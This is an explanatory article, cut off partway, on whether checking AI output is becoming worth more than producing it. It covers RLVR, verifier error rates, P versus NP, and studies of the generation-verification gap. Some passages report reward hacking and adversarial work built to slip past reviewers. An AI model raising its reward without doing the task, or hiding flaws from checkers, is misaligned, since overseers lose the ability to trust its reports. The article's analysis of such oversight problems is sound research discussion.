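# Verifiers and generators: whether checking AI output is becoming worth more than producing it

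## What verifiers and generators are, and the argument about their value

In research on artificial intelligence, a generator produces a candidate answer, program, proof or plan, and a verifier judges it. A person or a machine can fill either role, and a single language model can fill both by writing an answer and then grading it. Some researchers and economists argue that AI is making generation cheap, and that reliable checking will therefore hold or gain value. In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematician Cook (2025) gives the example of an AI whose work is correct 90% of the time, which could be very valuable if its users can find the incorrect 10%.

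Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The generator is a language model, which lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them up and writes 77 in a box at the end of its reply. The verifier is a few lines of code that extract the number from the box, compare it with the 77 in an answer key, and return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The code doesn't need to work with primes because somebody worked out the sum beforehand. The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* presents this as a general trick, in which people do the research behind answer keys and test cases once, in advance, so that every later check is quick.

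Researchers have used separate language models to generate and check answers since at least 2021. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained one model to write solutions to school arithmetic problems and a second to estimate how likely each solution was to be correct. Letting the second model pick the best of 100 attempts helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

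### Five kinds of verifier

The strictest kind of verifier is a proof checker, a program such as Lean that confirms each step of a formally written proof. To check that the primes below 20 add up to 77, somebody has to write that statement and a proof of it in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every inference holds. The statement itself can still be wrong. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when a language model writes both the formal statement and the proof, the checker confirms the steps, but nobody has confirmed that the statement is the one people meant.

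Using an answer key takes far less work, because only the final answer has to be checked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It reports that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but that these checkers also reject, on average, between 7% and 14% of correct answers, often because of their format or notation.

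A programming task rarely has only one correct program, so programmers check a program by running it on a test suite, a set of inputs with known outputs. Suppose a program must sum the primes below any given number, and its two tests require 17 for the input 10 and 77 for the input 20. A program that lists the numbers from 2 up, crosses out only the larger multiples of 2 and 3, and sums the rest passes both tests, but it counts 25 as a prime when the input is above 25. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the fact that, if the tests are sound, failing one proves a program wrong, but passing them all doesn't prove it right. Real test suites also pass wrong programs. One team in Gupta and Joshi's survey searched for software repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench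 Verified, a standard benchmark of real bug fixes.

A model judge is a language model that reads the candidate and gives a verdict. It can follow the working as well as the last line and can grade an essay, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It also makes more mistakes than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. Each verdict also requires running the model, so a system that needs a judgment at each step uses more compute. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the judge need not be a strong model for pass-or-fail grading of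 olympiad proofs against a reference solution.

The last kind of verifier is the human expert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks human review as the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-stakes decisions, which is sensible given its cost. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) examines how to filter many candidates for experts, whose attention is limited, without discarding the rare valid one. Human review is also hard to plan. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, observes that people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but someone looking for errors doesn't know whether there are any. "When to stop verification is less obvious," she says in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity Gains* (Wilkins, 2026).

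Among these five kinds of verifier, the more expensive ones aren't always more reliable. A proof checker is the most reliable but covers the narrowest question, while an expert is slow and fallible but can judge whether the question was worth asking. In practice, engineers combine them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hybrid verifiers that run the tests first and then use a model to judge style or safety.

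### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. If a model writes "seventy-seven" in the box and the code looks for the digits, the result is a false negative.

False positives can be harder to notice. A model that takes 9 for a prime and forgets both 2 and 7 also arrives at 77, and a check against the answer key accepts it. That counts as a verifier error only if the designer wanted sound reasoning as well as the right number. Cobbe and colleagues faced this problem in 2021, when they labelled their training solutions by final answer alone, knowing that some had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

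People quote two different false positive rates, and they can be far apart. Gupta and Joshi use the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* uses the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also depends on how good the generator is. Suppose a model solves 1 in 100 of some very hard problems, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts the 10 right ones and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so about five in six of the accepted answers are wrong.

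### Training a model by reward

A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, with probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside it. If it is asked the same question 16 times, it will give 16 somewhat different replies. Training by reward uses that variety. Lambert summarizes the process as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating.

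If 4 of the 16 replies to the primes question end in 77, those four score 1 and the other twelve score 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program compares each reply's score with that average. The correct replies are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the model's adjustable numbers to make the text of the correct replies slightly more probable and the text of the wrong ones slightly less. The model doesn't need a worked solution to learn from. When the score comes from an automatic check, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

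The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known early demonstration of RLVR. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by generating 16 replies to each question and using answer keys and test cases to assign rewards. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review excerpted by Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model.

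The arithmetic also shows two limits. First, if all 16 replies are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so it must sometimes succeed before training can help. Second, the procedure reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so it reinforces a reply that reached 77 by way of 9 as much as a sound one.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that checking is becoming more valuable rests on five linked premises, each of which has been both defended and questioned.

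1. *Many tasks are easier to check than to do, for people and for models.* Wei's examples include Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check, and Cobbe and colleagues described verification as simpler than generation in general. Wei also gives counterexamples, such as fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. Feigh argues in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association reprinted, that the time and effort of checking often offset what office workers gain from AI. There is a selection problem as well: someone who reasons from Sudoku has started from a puzzle that is easy to check.

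2. *What can be checked automatically can be trained, so producing it becomes cheap.* Wei defends this, and so does Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, for whom the question is how far an AI can practise a task. The doubts are mostly about reach. Guo and colleagues concede that a dependable automatic check is hard to build for a task such as writing, and the economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest productivity gains from AI partly because many hard tasks offer no objective measure of success to learn from.

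3. *The checks stay reliable when models are trained hard against them.* Lambert considers models robust in this respect on mathematics and code, and Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that went further, on the ground that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Their own survey contradicts it. So does the analysis by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, who worked out conditions under which a model's reward rises while its correctness falls. That is a case of reward hacking: raising the score without doing the intended task better.

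4. *Checking what people actually want remains scarce.* This is the central claim of Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, where computing power keeps pushing down the cost of automating a task and the limits of human time hold up the cost of verifying it. Companies that use AI to check AI are betting the other way. Catalini and colleagues call that a tempting shortcut, because a generator and a checker with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

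5. *The scarce input earns the money.* Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit". The economist Pascual Restrepo has a model with a very different ending. Computers eventually take over every task that growth depends on, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Human checkers would have no special claim in such an economy.

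### Easier, scarcer and better paid

People who make this argument tend to conflate three claims about checking: that it is easier than producing, that it is scarcer, and that it is better paid. Ease depends on how much work a task takes, scarcity on how much checking people need and how much they can get, and pay on whether anyone will buy it.

The easier checking is, the less scarce it tends to be. A computer can compare one 77 with another in a tiny fraction of a second, so nobody earns a living by doing it. The argument avoids contradiction because it uses "checking" in two senses. Premises 1 to 3 are mainly about checks that a machine can run, while premises 4 and 5 are about judgments that no machine check covers, such as whether a plan suits the client or a program does what its users need.

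Cheap production of work that machines can check does not by itself create a shortage of people to check everything else. The shortage arises only if AI also produces large amounts of work that no automatic check covers and that is good enough to be worth somebody's time. Karpathy is cautious about whether it will, since AI's skill at such work has to come from imitation or from training on other tasks that happens to carry over. Catalini and colleagues are much more confident, and describe a growing "Runaway Risk Zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but that humans cannot afford to verify.

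Scarcity also doesn't guarantee that people will be paid for checking. In Feigh's account, the checking falls to employees who are already responsible for the finished work, and they lose time to it. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect that many firms will find it profitable to deploy unverified AI output and leave others to bear the risk. Such firms have little reason to pay a checker. Murray describes something similar in software, where people review AI-written code line by line until there is more than they can realistically audit, and often "the code ships anyway."

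## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

The first premise, that many tasks are easier to check than to do, is older than language models and doesn't depend on them. A task has an asymmetry of verification if checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, whoever does the work. Computer scientists have studied one precise form of this asymmetry for more than fifty years, and some of the confidence in the premise comes from their research.

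### P and NP

Theorists measure a task by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. They call a method fast if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. For an input of length 100, the square is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A method that tries every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices needs about 10^30 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

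P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a witness, a reasonably short piece of information that lets a fast method confirm the "yes". For the question of whether a given sudoku has a solution, the witness is a completed grid. A checker confirms it by looking for repeats in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues. Finding the grid can take a lot of trial and error, and the amount can grow very quickly for larger sudokus.

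Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer directly. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse also holds, so that every problem "whose solution can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly," as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) puts it. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), traces the question to a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions to machines. Stephen Cook gave the problem its modern form in 1971. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. P versus NP itself is still open, though most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

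If P and NP differ, some problems, such as large sudokus, have solutions that are easy to check but that no fast method can always find. This applies to the worst cases, so most individual puzzles may still be easy to solve, and it doesn't identify which practical tasks are hard.

The prime factors of a large number can be much easier to check than to find. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is "practically impossible". Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. People rely on its difficulty because decades of effort have produced no good shortcut, though partial ones do turn up. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs,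 2026) reports progress against the smaller keys used in RSA, an encryption system that depends on factoring, while keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. In December 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed a new discovery that threatens encryption algorithms now in use, but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

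Mathematics has a more vivid example of something hard to find and easy to check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau-Siegel zeros, which number theorists had tried to rule out for decades, do not exist. The proof took eight pages, and Ben Green of Oxford later cut it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ. The evidence for that is weak, because one short proof that people missed can't show that no fast method of finding proofs exists, and a machine did find this one.

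### Work done in advance

Outside complexity theory, Wei sorts tasks into three rough groups. Some tasks are easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku or writing the code behind a website like Instagram. A team of engineers takes years to write that code, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers is one example, since the obvious check is to add them again. Writing a data-processing script is another, if somebody has to read it line by line to check it.

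An essay full of factual claims takes longer to check than to produce, and so does a new diet. In Wei's example, anybody can propose to "eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether the diet is good for a general population would take years.

The Instagram example is weaker than the others. A layperson can see that photographs load and messages arrive, but not whether a stranger could read those messages. How easy the website is to check depends on which property is being checked, so a task belongs to a group only once someone has decided what to check.

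People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests in advance, as Wei points out. Once one person has added the two 900-digit numbers, everyone else can check an answer by comparing digits. Sometimes the preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle many answers, but checkers still have to look up the obscure ones.

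Preparation spreads the work over many checks rather than removing it. Suppose an answer key takes an hour to prepare and each comparison takes a second. Over 10,000 answers to the same question, the key adds about a third of a second to each check. For a single answer, it adds the whole hour, and the checker might as well have solved the problem. Answer keys therefore suit exams and model training, where many attempts at one question need grading. If nobody knows the answer yet, there is no key to prepare, and any difference in difficulty between checking and producing has to come from the task itself.

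### Easy to make, hard to recognise

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks complexity theory has misled people here. He observes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who have spent a long time on P versus NP often conclude that verification is easier than generation. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can conclude only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

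His counterexample comes from outside NP. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one line that prints a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If a program H always gave the correct verdict, somebody could write a program D that runs H on D itself, loops for ever if the verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "runs for ever". Either verdict on D would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

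Several readers objected that the producer and the checker face different problems in this comparison. A sudoku's solver and checker work on the same puzzle, but someone asked to write a program that halts can choose any such program, while the checker must handle whatever program it is given. One commenter restated the claim as saying that producing one thing with some property can be much easier than deciding, without extra information, whether any given thing has it. That version is correct, and it describes much ordinary delegation. A reader of Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) noted that people who write code can keep to methods they understand well, but people who review it may have to deal with anything.

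Another commenter on the halting post proposed a simpler example, the semiprime, which is the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying 101 by 103 gives the semiprime 10,403. Someone who receives only 10,403 has to search for divisors, and trying the primes in order finds none until the 26th, 101. If the two primes have 1000 digits each, the multiplication is still quick, but no published method can recognise the product as a semiprime in a reasonable time. A computer can quickly show that the product isn't prime, but not whether it has two prime factors or more.

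The difficulty disappears if the maker also hands over the two factors. The checker multiplies them, compares the result with the number, and confirms that each factor is prime. For 101 and 103, the checker can confirm this by trying to divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. For 1000-digit numbers, the checker can use fast primality tests. The factors are a witness, and providing them here takes no extra computation because the maker had them from the start.

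The same remedy applies to halting. As one of Wentworth's critics pointed out, verifying in complexity theory means checking a proof of the answer, and the generator in Wentworth's example never supplied one. A client could require every program to come with a proof that it halts, and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Checking such a proof is routine, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

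Checking can be as hard as producing. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. To prove that the code does what the client wants, someone must first write down what the client wants in a formal language, which Wentworth thinks takes at least as much work as writing the code. He also imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best for him, given his long-term values. He couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about them. A reader replied that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem, so P and NP have little bearing on it. The reader is right, and the same is true of much of what people delegate.

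### Sending it back

In the comments on the halting post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that most people's intuitions come from everyday experience rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

He compared halting to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anybody can make a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the person who asked for it can request a taller one instead. Likewise, a client who wants a program that halts might receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. The client can ask the programmer for a different program instead of working out whether this one halts.

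This policy accepts false negatives to avoid false positives. The false negatives matter little when another candidate is easy to produce and some candidates are clearly good. The policy fails when every candidate is unclear, as with the diet, where a second proposal would also need years of testing.

Christiano also argues that flaws can be easier to confirm than to find. A security hole in a large program is hard to find because an attacker can hide it in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. Once somebody has correctly pointed it out, confirming it is usually easy. People could therefore use one AI system to look for faults in another's work, and would have to judge only the faults it reported. The alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

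Wentworth replied that the halting example matters most when an adversary is trying to get bad work accepted. An adversary looks for cases that fool the person as well as the test. Such a case won't look borderline, so the person won't ask for another. Christiano answered that somebody else could then expose the trick, and that he would be far more impressed by a vulnerability that stayed hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

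Another commenter saw a gap in this answer. An AI can report a problem, people can fix it, and the AI can look again, but however often they repeat this, they never know that the code is sound. A security hole is a witness that a program is unsafe, but "this program has no holes" is a claim about every possible input, and usually nobody has a short witness for it. Theorists call a question co-NP if its "no" answers have witnesses, and one commenter placed questions like "does this plan avoid hiding a message?" closer to co-NP than to NP. Programmers know the problem from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence. *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the remark but objects to how people use it.

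How much this matters depends on how much harm one missed error would do. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, he expected almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either, under the same penalty for including an error. For fraud, Christiano thought a meaningful chance of getting caught was enough to make delegation work. That is reasonable for ordinary fraud, where the loss is limited and the threat of punishment deters people, but much less so if a single undetected failure would be disastrous.

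They also disagreed about how to read the evidence. Christiano hadn't seen attacks that were hard to recognise once explained. Wentworth replied that he would expect not to notice such attacks even if they were common, so their apparent absence shows very little. That is a fair objection to relying on casual observation, but Christiano could get around it by looking at cases where the truth comes out later. If one person says a program is vulnerable and another can't follow the argument, the first can prove it by breaking in. Christiano had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. This supports his view that people can confirm a flaw once it is pointed out, but it doesn't show how many flaws nobody finds.

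### One hose or two

The two men had already argued about a portable air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth described the top-rated new model on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars out of 5. It had a single hose, which blew hot air out of the window. Air that leaves a room has to be replaced, so the machine also drew warm air into the house from outside. A second hose, bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away, would have avoided this. None of the reviews he saw mentioned the problem, and he concluded that manufacturers have no reason to fix a flaw that buyers don't notice.

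Christiano doubted that the flaw was large. Each unit of exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures, and each unit of replacement air brings heat back in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. The machine therefore loses this share of its cooling:

(outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature)

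With air at 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F in the exhaust, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. In practice he expected 25% to 30%, which he thought many buyers might accept for the convenience of one hose. He also pointed to product tests and official efficiency ratings. Wentworth looked into both and found that one set of tests had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the room, where the flaw hardly matters.

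In *Preregistration*, published in April 2022, Wentworth planned to add a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and measure how far below the outdoor temperature it kept a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the gap would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his best guess was that it would double. In a comment on the plan, Christiano predicted an increase of 33% to 43%.

Both were wrong on the measure they had agreed on. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures on the high fan setting as 18.7°F with one hose and 22.2°F with two, an increase of 19%. On the low setting the increase was 10%. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outside even with the machine off, so most of the gap was not caused by the air conditioner. Wentworth then compared the room with its temperature when the machine was off, and found that one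 hose had cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. The exhaust with one hose had also been only about 100°F, much cooler than Christiano had assumed. When Wentworth put the measured temperatures into Christiano's formula, it gave two hoses an advantage of 75% to 180%.

Wentworth sensibly warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he hadn't planned in advance. If we instead subtract the 13.1°F from the two gaps on the high setting, 5.6°F and 9.1°F remain, and the advantage falls to about 60%. On the low setting, it falls to under 30%. The better subtraction depends on whether the room's temperature without cooling follows the weather outside or the rest of the building, and the experiment can't show which.

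The result also did not settle whether buyers were making a mistake. Wentworth thought they obviously were, since a hose costs at most $20 and the machine $300 to $500. A commenter who had designed consumer products replied that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature on a hot day, which is what it was meant to do, and that people who want two hoses can buy a machine that has them.

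In this episode, confirming the flaw was easier than measuring it. Once Wentworth pointed out the single hose, Christiano immediately agreed that it drew in warm air, which fits Christiano's view that a correctly identified flaw is easy to confirm. But measuring how much the flaw mattered took two months, and even an experiment both men had discussed beforehand turned out to measure mostly something else. So checking a product can be hard, but that doesn't make it harder than producing one. A buyer who can't tell that an air conditioner needs a second hose would have even more trouble building an air conditioner.

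### The version that survives

Checking is sometimes harder than producing. It is easier to write a program that halts than to tell whether a given program halts, and easier to multiply two primes than to tell whether a given number is the product of two primes. An essay without factual errors is also easier to write than to check, at least when the writer knows the subject.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. If a question is well defined and the producer has to supply the grounds for an answer, checking need not be harder than producing, and is often far easier. That it need not be harder follows from a commenter's argument against Wentworth. If somebody has a reliable method of answering the question, a checker can ignore the supplied grounds, run the same method and compare results. At worst, the two jobs take the same work, as with the 900-digit sum. This assumes the checker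 can use the producer's method. Whether checking is far easier depends on the task. It is for Sudoku and factoring, though in theory this rests on the unproved assumption that no fast method of solving them exists.

This version also explains why an essay or a diet can take longer to check than to produce. The writer may have made a claim without looking it up, and the person who proposed the diet hadn't run a trial. If they had to supply sources and trial results, they would do much of the checker's work themselves. The shortage of checking therefore depends partly on what people ask producers to provide.

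Some requests remain hard to check even then. If a client wants code without security holes, the code has to be secure for every possible input, and passing a set of tests doesn't show that.

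## Whether language models judge better than they produce

Anyone who knows the rules can easily check a completed sudoku, but a language model may still check it badly. Asymmetry of verification is a property of the task. Researchers use the generation-verification gap to measure how much better a model judges answers than it produces them.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the gap in a way that several later studies have adopted or adapted. They have a model answer each question many times and rate its own answers, then discard the ones it rates poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, then accepts 45 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Of the 75 accepted answers, 60% are right, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

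If the model simply accepts or rejects each answer, the gap depends on three numbers: its accuracy p, the share a of right answers that it accepts, and the share b of wrong answers that it accepts. The accepted answers that are right make up pa of the total, and the accepted answers that are wrong make up (1 − p)b. Dividing the first by their sum and subtracting p gives

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

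The gap is therefore positive only if the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A model that approves every answer has no gap, even if the task is easy to check.

Song and colleagues tested this on 288 four-by-four sudokus. The version of the Chinese model Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 2% of them, and filtering its own answers didn't help. The version with 72 billion parameters solved about 9%, and after filtering, 26% of the answers it kept were right. Filtering clearly helped only the largest models on these puzzles, but it helped many smaller ones on school arithmetic, where checking isn't as much easier than solving. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training text included people checking arithmetic but rarely anyone checking a sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results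 and did not test it.

### Model size and ways of asking

Song and colleagues took most of their measurements from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. Each model answered every question 128 times and then judged each answer once. The researchers compared several ways of asking for the judgment. In the multiple-choice method, they read off the probability the model gives the word "Correct". In the reasoned methods, the model writes an explanation, then gives a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

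The table shows their results for the Qwen-1.5 family on 1,320 school arithmetic problems. The multiple-choice column gives results after keeping the highest-rated answers to each question, and the reasoned columns give results after keeping answers that scored at least 8.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap, multiple choice (points) | Gap, reasoned score (points) | Relative gap, reasoned score (%) |
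|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The smallest model gained nothing from checking itself. Song and colleagues report the same for two other small models, Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, but their detailed results don't fully support this, because both models had gaps of 2 to 5 points under some versions of the multiple-choice method. That method was also erratic in larger models, and it made the 14-billion-parameter model's answers worse. The reasoned methods gave every medium-sized and large model a positive gap, usually of only 2 to 4 points.

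The last column shows the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room left for improvement. Song and colleagues argue that the plain gap is unfair to strong models, because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point and its few errors are probably subtle. They calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results. With reasoned scores, the relative gap tended to rise with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but the plain gap did not.

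Part of that rise comes from dividing by a smaller number. Between the 4-billion and 72-billion models, the plain gap stayed at about 2 points while the room for improvement halved, from 50 points to 25, which by itself would roughly double the relative gap. The rise still means something, because the larger models had to find rarer and probably subtler errors to gain the same 2 points. But it doesn't show that judging improves faster than producing as models grow. Song and colleagues also didn't find the pattern in two of the three families of chat models they tried.

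Training can shrink the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on those of their own answers that they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and used the last answer to guide training. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2 to 4 points on average, and the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%. A smaller gap can therefore be good news if the model now produces answers it could previously only recognise.

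On trivia, language models were almost no better at judging answers than at producing them. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 factual questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgments improved this by less than a point. Filtering helped the smaller versions no more. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little. DeepSeek later reported that models also showed no gap between judging and producing written proofs.

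### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers have been using one name for at least three different gaps. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when somebody can pick a name out of a list but can't remember it unprompted. A computational gap comes from tasks that are easier to check than to solve, such as sudoku. An aesthetic gap appears when a model prefers writing better than its own, much as people can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap because right and wrong are clear and they could control exactly which sentences taught the model each fact.

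They measure the two abilities separately. The generation utility is the average probability that the model answers an open question correctly. The verification utility imagines a user who proposes an answer, which is wrong with probability α:

verification utility = (1 − α) × P(model accepts a right answer) + α × P(model rejects a wrong answer)

If only one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that accepts everything scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore also calculate a corrected utility. They subtract the larger of α, the share of proposals that are wrong, and 1 − α, which is the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. In their experiments α is 0.5, so they subtract 0.5. When a model judges its own answers instead of a user's, α is the model's own error rate. The score also depends on which wrong answers the researchers choose, since it is much easier to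 reject "banana" as the capital of France than "London".

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts for the experiment, because nobody knows how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, and the results would have been hard to interpret. The facts covered six categories, such as medicine and politics, with 25 in each. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on them, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The test questions were not in the training data. The tests also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, to catch a model that had merely learned to answer yes whenever the name appeared.

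In every family, the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For a while they judged proposed answers well above chance but could produce almost no correct answers themselves. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts the training sentences, improved smoothly and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

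The models' ability to judge the invented facts also outlasted their ability to produce them. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models.

In the third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in all ten sentences and trained the models on the new version. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer. When asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong, and real news often doesn't either. For example, a report that names a new minister may not mention the previous one. A model in this state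 is a poor verifier of the facts that have changed, even though its own answers are up to date.

These results seem to contradict Song and colleagues' finding on trivia. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia covered well-known facts, for which the gap between the two abilities had already closed. That can't be the whole explanation, since even the largest Qwen-2 model got more than half of the questions wrong. The source of the wrong answers probably matters too. Song and colleagues asked models to reject errors they had just made, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the errors from outside. A model that wrongly remembers Sydney as the capital of Australia may easily reject Perth, but it will tend to accept Sydney.

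### Learning to check without learning to solve

A model can also learn to judge a kind of problem that it can't solve at all. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved this for an implicit reward model, a language model that scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

score = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

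Here β is a fixed positive number. Raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to write that answer, so one might expect that a model learning to score right answers well would also have to learn to produce them.

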